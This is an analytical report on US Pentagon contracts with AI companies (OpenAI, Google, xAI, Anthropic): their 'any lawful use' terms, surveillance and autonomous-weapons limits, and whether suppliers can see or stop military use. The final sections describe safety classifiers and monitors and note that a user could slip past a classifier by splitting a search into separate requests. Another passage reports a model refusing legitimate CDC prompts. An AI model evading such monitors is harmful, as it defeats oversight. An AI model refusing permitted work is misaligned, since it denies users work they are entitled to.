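Events in Los Angeles show how slowly the limits can take effect. Trump sent troops there in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. In September, almost three months after the deployment, a federal judge ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using them for crowd control and traffic blockades. Most of the troops had already left by then. The government had argued that protecting federal staff and property was lawful, and it appealed the ruling.

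### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

As Warren wrote, no US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them either, "contrary to a number of news reports". The law of war applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A weapon that cannot be used within those rules is unlawful, but they do not require a person to approve each shot.

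The more specific rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is the one Warren asked about, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a March briefing, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The requirement does not mean manual control or a human "in the loop". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

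That position is reasonable, because a ship's defenses may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the same procedure would not suit a drone searching for people in a town. But a supplier or senator cannot tell from the wording alone what the Pentagon will permit.

Three senior officials must approve a fully autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They must approve it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing Michael. The weapon must pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. If it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request operator input. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

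Some systems do not need the senior reviews. These include supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, provided the weapons do not target people. They also include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

It is not always clear whether a weapon belongs in that last category. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the software has selected the targets. Just Security said it knew of no reports that the US military had deployed offensive fully autonomous weapons, and of no direct Pentagon denial.

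The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Such a need is most likely to arise in a war, when the pressure to field an untested weapon would also be greatest.

The directive also does not cover non-weapon systems or autonomous cyber capabilities. This is a large gap for the May 1 agreements, since a language model on a classified network is more likely to analyze intelligence or suggest targets than to steer a missile. If an officer approves the model's suggestion and a pilot carries out the strike, no fully autonomous weapon is involved, even if the officer spent only seconds on the decision. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right.

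### Did the directive change in 2026?

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered Hegseth on June 5 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, with annual reviews afterwards. A month later, Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify the directive. Since the president had already publicly told him to, she would have learned more by asking what he planned to change.

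Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had already raised that issue in a June 12 letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The 90 days ended on September 3, but no updated directive had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or made changes without publishing them. A law from December 2023 requires it to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Warren's committee should learn of any changes even if the public does not. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but a committee vote does not bind the Pentagon.

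Hegseth is building an organization that will want such weapons quickly. He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and its planners aim to have it operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This suggests that Trump does not want to remove people entirely, but the understanding is not a statute, and a person can be "involved" in a decision in many ways.

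### The case for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's argument starts with Michael's point that elected officials, not suppliers, should set the limits. Voters can replace politicians who set bad rules for the military, but a company can change its usage policy whenever it likes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually favors tighter limits on government surveillance, agrees that Congress should settle which uses are lawful. It was commenting on the Anthropic case, in which the judge had declined to settle that question.

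The Pentagon also has a practical argument. Michael fears that a refusal could stop the software in the middle of a fight, when the supplier's staff may not know most of the classified facts or have time to learn them. In his June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Without an "any lawful use" standard, the military might also face eight sets of rules from its eight suppliers, and switching to a backup model in the middle of an operation could change what it was allowed to do.

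Finally, a contract cannot make an unlawful use lawful. In the same memorandum, Trump prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" with AI and made commanders accountable for obeying privacy law. FISA and the Posse Comitatus Act carry criminal penalties, whereas a supplier can usually do little more than end its contract or sue. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

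The argument about operations is the strongest of these, but it is only an argument against giving a supplier the power to shut off its system. A contract can prohibit a use in advance without giving the supplier that power.

### Who decides what is lawful?

The main reply is that the Pentagon would be judging its own conduct. Tillipman writes that under an "any lawful use" contract, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A supplier that disagrees can start a dispute, but the result may take months or years, and by then the Pentagon will have done what the supplier objected to. OpenAI's published terms, which refer to existing laws and policies, have the same problem.

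The government has relied on a secret legal interpretation to justify surveillance before. From 2006 the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute that allowed the government to demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued in secret that all the records were relevant, and the FISA court agreed. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the program to the public in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized it, and Congress ended it that year. Defenders of the Pentagon's position can fairly say that the courts and Congress corrected the error, though they did so nine years after collection under the statute began, and only after a leak.

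People who suspect that the government is watching them also struggle to get a court to hear their case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages, and the program's secrecy kept them from getting that proof.

Military lawyers inside the Pentagon are supposed to catch unlawful plans early. Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025. In a March 2026 letter, Warner and five colleagues cited the "routine sidelining of military attorneys" during lethal operations in Latin America as a reason to distrust the standard (U.S. Senate, 2026). If they are right, the Pentagon has weakened the check its argument most depends on.

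The administration can also change some of the rules it promises to obey. Trump's June memorandum revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) says the administration considers the Biden-era guardrails too restrictive. The Constitution still protects those rights, but a clear ban written for AI is gone. Trump ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, so the public may not be able to read all the new limits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the June memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as "lip service".

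A supplier would not necessarily be a better judge. A company has commercial interests, sees little of the military's work, and may drop a limit when a competitor offers to work without one. Its restrictions also cover only its own model. The case for contract limits is therefore strongest where the law is permissive or the supplier knows something the Pentagon does not. The law is permissive about purchased data, so even a scrupulous official could approve the search of the city around the naval base. And because the supplier has usually tested its model more than anyone else, it is likely to know more than the Pentagon about how reliable the model would be in a weapon.

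## What is known of the contracts themselves?

A contract can forbid uses that the law allows, such as searching phone records around the naval base, but no complete agreement for classified use is public. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its agreement, and The Intercept has obtained several hundred redacted pages, mostly from the 2025 prototype contracts. Reporters have described Google's terms, citing anonymous sources. For most of the other companies, little is public beyond the phrase "lawful use".

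### What OpenAI published in February

On February 28, 2026, the day after it reached its deal, OpenAI posted what it called "the relevant language". It also listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. For all three, the published clauses are narrower than the stated bans.

OpenAI's published terms begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI therefore accepted the baseline in Hegseth's January memo. The added conditions may not restrict much, since the military sets its own operational requirements and the published text doesn't identify the protocols.

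The Pentagon agreed not to let the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon's lawyers conclude that no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't apply to it. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that later helped The Intercept sue for contract records, wrote that the clause does not do "anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon. Warren quoted that passage to Hegseth in March.

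That goes slightly too far. The same paragraph repeats the directive's requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems be rigorously tested before deployment. If the Pentagon skipped the tests, OpenAI could argue that the Pentagon had broken the contract as well as its own policy. But the clause doesn't stop the Pentagon from using the model in an autonomous weapon that has passed its tests. Most readers of OpenAI's red line would assume that it does.

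The limit on high-stakes decisions in OpenAI's published clause has the same condition. It covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law or policy, so it adds no new requirement for human approval.

The surveillance paragraph has a similar weakness. The Pentagon promised to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities when handling private information for intelligence activities, but these already bound it. It also agreed not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", but almost any rule would count as a constraint. Pentagon lawyers could also argue that purchased phone locations are not private, because the department's manual treats information that the public can buy as publicly available. The contract's limits on domestic law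 enforcement repeat prohibitions already in the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws.

The phrase "mass surveillance" does not appear in these clauses, although OpenAI wrote on the same page that its contract made the exclusion of mass domestic surveillance "explicit". Critics quickly noticed the gap. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, conceded that the company could not stop an agency from buying commercial datasets. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that she said the contract nonetheless made a ban on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition of use, but did not respond when pressed on where the contract says so. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, could not point to a clause either. He said both sides interpreted the contract as barring bulk collection and analysis, and he promised more details within days.

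Field's *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* reports that OpenAI gave The Verge a firmer answer, saying the Pentagon could not use the system for bulk, open-ended analysis of Americans' data. Both sides may well have intended this. Their shared interpretation helps while they are still in their jobs, but a future Pentagon lawyer would start from the contract's wording.

### Did the contract freeze the law?

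OpenAI wrote that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon could not loosen the limits later by changing its policies. If that is right, the wording would answer one of the strongest objections to "any lawful use", which is that the executive branch controls many of the rules.

The published clauses support OpenAI only in part. The weapons paragraph cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, but the date is in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, which would ordinarily mean whatever policy is in force when the Pentagon uses the system. The surveillance paragraph names the National Security Act of 1947 and FISA of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and probably no one meant to apply the 1978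 text.

OpenAI's national security lead said the company intended "all lawful use" to mean lawful at the time of signing, according to Astral Codex Ten. A court would look first at the text but might also consider that intention. The full agreement may contain a clause that settles the matter. Tillipman also said that without the whole document, the public cannot judge how the freeze works or whether anyone could enforce it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), which appeared two days after the clauses did, discusses an exchange in which a user on X raised the same doubt with Altman.

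The question took on practical importance in June, when Trump ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon must keep testing systems that use OpenAI's models to the 2023 standard, whatever the new directive requires. But the Pentagon can narrow the ban on independently directing weapons by rewriting its own policy if OpenAI is wrong about the undated sentence.

### The March amendment

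Altman went back to Michael after the backlash, and the two sides agreed on further language about surveillance. OpenAI announced it on March 2. They had not formally signed it by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In September, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the signed agreement reflected the company's red lines. This suggests that the parties completed the amendment, but no signed copy is public.

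The amendment has two sentences. In the first, the parties agree that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, which begins "For the avoidance of doubt", the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. That includes buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

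This is an improvement on the February text. It mentions purchased data, which the earlier clauses did not, and it covers domestic surveillance in general rather than only mass surveillance, so on its face it also protects a single person. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called it a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

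The first of Tillipman's two objections concerns the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. She thinks the second interpretation fits the rest of the agreement better, because OpenAI defined its limits throughout by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets. Anthropic had reportedly wanted prohibitions that did not depend on such laws and policies.

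The breadth of the ban gives this interpretation some further support. The Pentagon can lawfully wiretap a suspected foreign spy in Chicago with a FISA court order. Read literally, the amendment would stop it from using OpenAI's model to analyze that wiretap. The Pentagon may have been willing to give that up, but it had just ended its relationship with Anthropic over a narrower restriction. Its lawyers would therefore have reason to argue that the opening phrase preserves lawful surveillance.

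The second sentence is OpenAI's best answer. The Pentagon considers buying location data generally lawful, so a ban on using purchased data to track Americans has no purpose unless it forbids something the law allows. Courts usually try to give each part of a contract some effect, and a judge who did so would probably conclude that the amendment goes beyond existing law, at least on purchased data.

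Tillipman's objection to "intentionally" is harder to answer. As far as outsiders can tell, the contract does not define "domestic surveillance". If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign intelligence service's contacts and it returned a list that included 300 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it had aimed at the foreigners and that the Americans' names were incidental. Compliance would depend on how an official described the task rather than what the model produced. Tillipman warned that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" without a definition that covers such foreseeable results or a process for handling them.

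Legal Advocates also thought that "intentional" and "deliberate" left too much room for incidental collection and analysis, and expected the government to use that room. The history of Section 702 gives that expectation some basis. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called such qualifiers "weasel words" that let the government publicly commit to limits while keeping flexibility in practice.

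The second sentence is also worded more weakly than it needed to be. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, asked why the parties wrote that the Pentagon "understands" the limitation to prohibit something, rather than that the limitation prohibits it. A hostile lawyer could argue that the difference matters. Carson also suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" might require watching someone over time, so a single question about who visited a mosque and then booked a flight would not count. This reading seems strained, but unusual ones have succeeded in national security law before, as the NSA's collection of phone records showed.

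The amendment gives OpenAI a good argument against the search in the naval base example, since naming people one by one from purchased data is hard to describe as accidental. The Pentagon would reply that it was looking for foreign agents and had no interest in the other residents. OpenAI would probably have the better case, which it could not have said in February, but it would have to find out about the search to make that case.

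### The promise about intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced on March 2 that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. This may be the most useful of OpenAI's limits, because those agencies do much of the surveillance that worries critics, and it is easier to check who uses a service than what they use it for.

OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" this promise, but the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include it. The full agreement may contain such a clause, or the Pentagon may only have given an assurance, which it could withdraw more easily. EFF argued that secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

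The promise also depends on what counts as an intelligence agency. US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, had a separate contract with OpenAI. HigherGov lists it as a one-year agreement from October 2025, worth $3.5 million, for training on an AI platform. Poulson noted in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the contract was active when OpenAI made its announcement, and described it as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, previously led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

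This does not show that anyone broke the promise. Cyber Command has shared a leader with the NSA, but it is a military command, and staff training is not surveillance. Still, the contract shows why the boundary matters. Other military commands have intelligence staffs, and OpenAI's February clauses set rules for "intelligence activities", which suggests that the parties expected some users outside the excluded agencies to do such work.

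### The papers The Intercept obtained

OpenAI chose which clauses to publish. When The Intercept (2026) asked the company for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. The Intercept then obtained records from the government through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, and published its findings on September 8. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in its articles.)

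The release has more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Most concern the 2025 prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and their later amendments. One document relates to OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies, so the release contains much more about the contracts that preceded the dispute than about the agreements Warren asked to see.

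The Pentagon and the companies planned to work closely together under the prototype contracts. All four contain an "information sharing" provision allowing the Pentagon to give the companies test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models performed and what they expected future models to do. Google was also to brief officials, in classified and unclassified settings, on how US adversaries use AI.

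The companies agreed to take part in simulated crises with the Pentagon and to forecast the risks of their own products. Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI". According to Biddle, the stated aim of the contracts with all four companies is to refine models for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies military AI, told Biddle that the papers cast "some doubt" on the limits the companies claim to have placed on the Pentagon. The papers show that the companies were partners in developing military uses, not just sellers. They are weaker evidence about the limits, because "autonomous systems" can include drones that carry supplies, and a company can help design military software while refusing to let it choose targets. Working more closely with the Pentagon might even help a supplier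 notice misuse.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the risk forecasts because she sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the dangers of their own products. She thinks independent assessors would serve the public better. The Pentagon wrote in the contracts that the companies' forecasts would help it avoid "strategic surprise". A developer's forecast is worth hearing because the developer usually knows its next model better than anyone else, but that is not a reason to rely on the forecast alone.

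Later versions of the contracts list additional products and services for the Pentagon, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The public spending record has even less detail about these changes. HigherGov shows that the potential value of OpenAI's prototype agreement rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999, alongside the one-year extension.

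The most relevant document is OpenAI's amendment of February 27, the day it reached its deal for classified use. One new clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government staff install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a type of warfare), so some could work close to military operations. The signed clause supports OpenAI's public statement in February that it would send engineers with security clearances.

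The same document has a section headed "System Oversight", in which the government redacted everything but the heading. The redacted text might contain the answers to several of Warren's questions, such as what OpenAI can monitor and who investigates a suspected breach, or it might only describe routine technical administration.

Biddle found no such oversight section in the released papers from Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their equivalents of OpenAI's classified deployment document. If the parties added an oversight section for classified use, it would naturally be missing from papers about the earlier prototypes.

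The Intercept's two September articles do not quote the released papers' version of the clauses that OpenAI published in February, so its reporting does not show whether those clauses match the signed text word for word. The March amendment cannot be in a document dated February 27.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One phrase in the release appeared to contradict OpenAI's public assurances. Contract version P00003 listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defined these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

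The Intercept had good grounds to treat the document as final. It had asked the Pentagon for signed contracts only, excluding drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government also signed a separate paper on February 6 recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

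Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, suggested that the document might have been a draft. He promised a full explanation of the mistake but stopped responding. Days later the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date. There was no public sign of a corrected version by early December.

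In OpenAI's denial, Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. He said OpenAI had "never agreed" to a requirement for minimal refusal rates. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's statement is narrower, because it would be true even if an earlier signed version had contained the phrase and since been replaced.

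OpenAI's account is plausible. Parties to a negotiation exchange drafts, and an official handling hundreds of pages could release the wrong file. The signed paper of February 6 proves that the two sides agreed to some text called P00003, but not that The Intercept received that text. Releasing the final version would probably settle the question, and either the Pentagon or OpenAI could have tried to release it. The February 27 amendment doesn't help, because the government redacted everything under the same heading about mission models.

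Neither side disputes that the Pentagon asked for the language. The request fits Hegseth's January memo and supports Tillipman's broader interpretation of it.

The phrase could mean several things. Khlaaf took it to mean "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean fewer refusals of lawful military requests. A model with ordinary consumer settings would be of little use for some of that work. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help The Intercept prioritize targets for drone strikes. A developer could reduce such refusals for military users while keeping others, such as a refusal to profile Americans. OpenAI wrote in February that it was not providing "guardrails off" models, and a model with few refusals would not necessarily contradict that. Without a list of the requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept, the phrase is too vague to show whether the red lines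 were at risk.

### Google's and xAI's terms

Google agreed to classified use of its Gemini models in late April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms, and other outlets largely relied on its account. The deal amended Google's 2025 prototype contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). The deal lets the Pentagon use the models for "any lawful government purpose".

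According to Tom's Hardware, Google's contract states that the Pentagon should not use the system for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Anthropic had refused both uses. But The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described the agreement as lacking the restrictions that Anthropic had obtained. Both accounts could be true if the contract's language is too weak to count as a restriction.

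The wording looks weak. In contracts, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" can be only advice. If the contract itself uses "should", Google might have nothing to enforce. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would allow mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it. "Appropriate" is also undefined, as it is in Directive 3000.09, where it gives the Pentagon flexibility.

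The contract also reportedly denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Because this covers any lawful decision, Google would have no veto if the Pentagon went against the contract's language on surveillance without breaking the law. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, criticized the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). His comment does not make clear whether he had read the contract or only the reports about it.

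Like Google, OpenAI may have no veto. According to Tillipman, Altman told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The clearer difference is in who controls the technical safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, whereas Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safeguards when the government asks. Axios reported that Google's contract seemed more permissive than OpenAI's, mainly because of this difference. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* notes that Google has confirmed the contract exists but has not commented on the details.

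Much less is known about xAI's agreement, even though xAI agreed to classified use before OpenAI or Google did. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had accepted terms similar to Google's, and Built In also described the language as similar. No outlet has published a clause about surveillance or weapons from xAI's classified agreement. xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions in September.

Altman predicted in March that at least one other company, "which I assume will be xAI", would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." The remark shows that he expected the Pentagon to have a more permissive supplier, but it is not evidence of xAI's terms, because he was guessing about a competitor while defending his own deal.

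### The other May 1 companies

Fortune also reported that NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to language similar to "any lawful purpose". The public has no text from any of their agreements, nor from Oracle's or Reflection's. What some of the companies are supplying is also unclear. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that NVIDIA makes graphics processors, AI development tools and its own open models, and that the Pentagon had not specified which products its agreement covers.

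The New York Times' sources said that at least some companies had obtained safeguards like those Anthropic wanted. They could have meant both the published OpenAI amendment and the reported Google language. If so, "akin to what Anthropic sought" overstates the similarity of Google's terms and fits OpenAI's better. The sources may also have meant clauses that nobody has reported.

### Did Anthropic's 2025 contract contain its two limits?

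Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's contract explicitly banned mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If it did, the Pentagon was trying to remove terms it had accepted. If it did not, Anthropic was asking for written guarantees that its contract had never contained.

Citing Anthropic's complaint in its lawsuit, Warren wrote in her March letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions in July 2025. The AI blogger thezvi likewise wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's contract explicitly included both red lines. In Tillipman's more cautious account, Anthropic said that its Pentagon contracts had never included the two uses.

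A contract that lists permitted uses and leaves out surveillance does not necessarily ban surveillance. In February, OpenAI said its own agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, but it qualified this with "based on what we know", so it may not have seen Anthropic's contract.

The accounts may differ because the limits were in Anthropic's usage policy. A contract can make such a policy binding by requiring the customer to follow it, without repeating its rules. The District Court found that Claude Gov's usage policy prohibited both uses while the Pentagon was using the model. Someone could reasonably describe that arrangement as the Pentagon agreeing to the limits, or as a contract that did not itself mention them.

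There was also more than one contract. Anthropic had its prototype agreement with the Pentagon, but the military used Claude on classified networks through Palantir. Tillipman explained that in such an arrangement, the developer's rights may depend on its commercial agreement with the contractor. A description of one of these agreements may therefore not apply to the other.

The released papers include Anthropic's prototype contract. Biddle did not report finding a clause with the two limits in it, but one could have been redacted. He wrote that the break came over a later amendment, when Anthropic refused to allow classified deployment without explicit prohibitions. Most likely, the Pentagon had accepted the limits through Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic wanted them in the contract in 2026 because Hegseth had ordered an end to such policies.

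In February, the Pentagon reportedly offered Anthropic a contract that would respect the two red lines "as appropriate", a qualifier that EFF compared to the language in OpenAI's amendment. The Atlantic reported that officials later agreed to drop those words, but that the talks collapsed because the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans. Three days later, OpenAI announced an amendment that restricts the use of purchased data for domestic surveillance. If The Atlantic's account is right, either the Pentagon gave OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic, or it believed that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the amendment still allowed the analysis it wanted.

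### The record by company

In this table, a limit is "confirmed" if an outsider can read it in a signed document or a court has found that it existed.

| Company | Contract text public | Limits claimed or reported | Limits confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Clauses it published in February and March; redacted prototype papers; one redacted document on classified use | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions; new agreement needed for intelligence agencies | None in The Intercept's reporting on the signed papers |
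| Google | Redacted prototype papers; phrases from the classified terms in the press | System "should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | None; Google has confirmed only that the contract exists |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Redacted prototype papers | None reported beyond lawful use | None |
| Anthropic (2025 contract only) | Redacted prototype papers | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Both, in the usage policy for Claude Gov; not in the contract itself |
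| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA | None | None reported for any of them by name beyond lawful use | None |
| Oracle | None | "Lawful use", in its press release | None |
| Reflection AI | None | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's announcement | None |

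## Can a supplier see or stop what its AI is used for?

In the last two questions of her letter to the seven companies, Warren (2026) asked what they can see of the military's use of their AI and whether they can stop that use. Most of them can probably see little of it and stop even less. OpenAI says it can do both, but outsiders can't check most of its account.

The eight companies in the May 1 announcement supply different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI's Grok) offer hosted models, which run on servers that users reach over a network. Reflection AI hands over the model itself, and NVIDIA may do the same. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide the computing power to run models. The table shows what each arrangement makes technically possible, though a contract may forbid some of it.

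| Product | Who can log a request | Who can block it | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Whoever runs the servers | Whoever runs the filters; the model may also refuse | The developer, by supplying a new version |
| Open-weight model | The Pentagon or its contractor | The Pentagon or its contractor; the model may also refuse | The Pentagon or its contractor |
| Cloud computing | The customer; the cloud company has technical records | The cloud company, but usually only by cutting off a whole service | Whoever supplies or holds the model |

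### Hosted models

Suppose the analyst in the naval base example asks a hosted model to name the owner of each phone. The request goes to a server in a secure data center, where a classifier may check it for signs of a forbidden use. The model then answers or refuses, depending on its training. A second classifier may check the answer before the analyst sees it, and the server may keep a record of the exchange.

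A developer that ran the server and the classifiers could read that record and block the request, but on a classified network it may run neither. The best-documented example is Claude Gov. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor. The Pentagon did not dispute this description.

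Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The monitor also could not intervene, whereas the safeguards on commercial Claude sometimes can. The court called the usage policy for Claude Gov "a purely contractual limit". If the analyst had used Claude Gov for the phone search, Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out.

Anthropic therefore had its technical influence before delivery. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they keep working on a network its developer cannot reach. Claude Gov might have refused to name the phones' owners, but Anthropic would not have known about the refusal, or about a reworded request that succeeded. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested before the Pentagon approved it.

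Refusals can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. In combat, the delay while such a problem is fixed could be dangerous.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Gemini or Grok. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safeguards at the government's request, which would leave it with little power to insist on blocking a use. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three companies' models were on GenAI.mil by the end of August. But that platform is cleared for sensitive unclassified data, and a company may have much less access on a secret network.

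### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI claims far more control than Anthropic had. In its February post, OpenAI wrote that it would supply its models only through the cloud, with "a safety stack that we run". It would keep "full discretion" over that stack, and could update its classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. Safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". OpenAI contrasted this with other developers, which it said relied mainly on usage policies. In Anthropic's case, the later court record on Claude Gov largely supports that contrast.

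If OpenAI's description is accurate, a classifier could block the phone search before the analyst received any names. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal because it could work at the moment of misuse.

The classifier would still have to recognize a forbidden search. A request to match phones to names can look the same whether the owners are foreign agents or American commuters, and the analyst could submit the phones one at a time. It also cannot determine whether a court has approved a search unless someone gives it that information. If OpenAI made the classifier strict enough to catch every forbidden search, it would probably block many permitted ones too.

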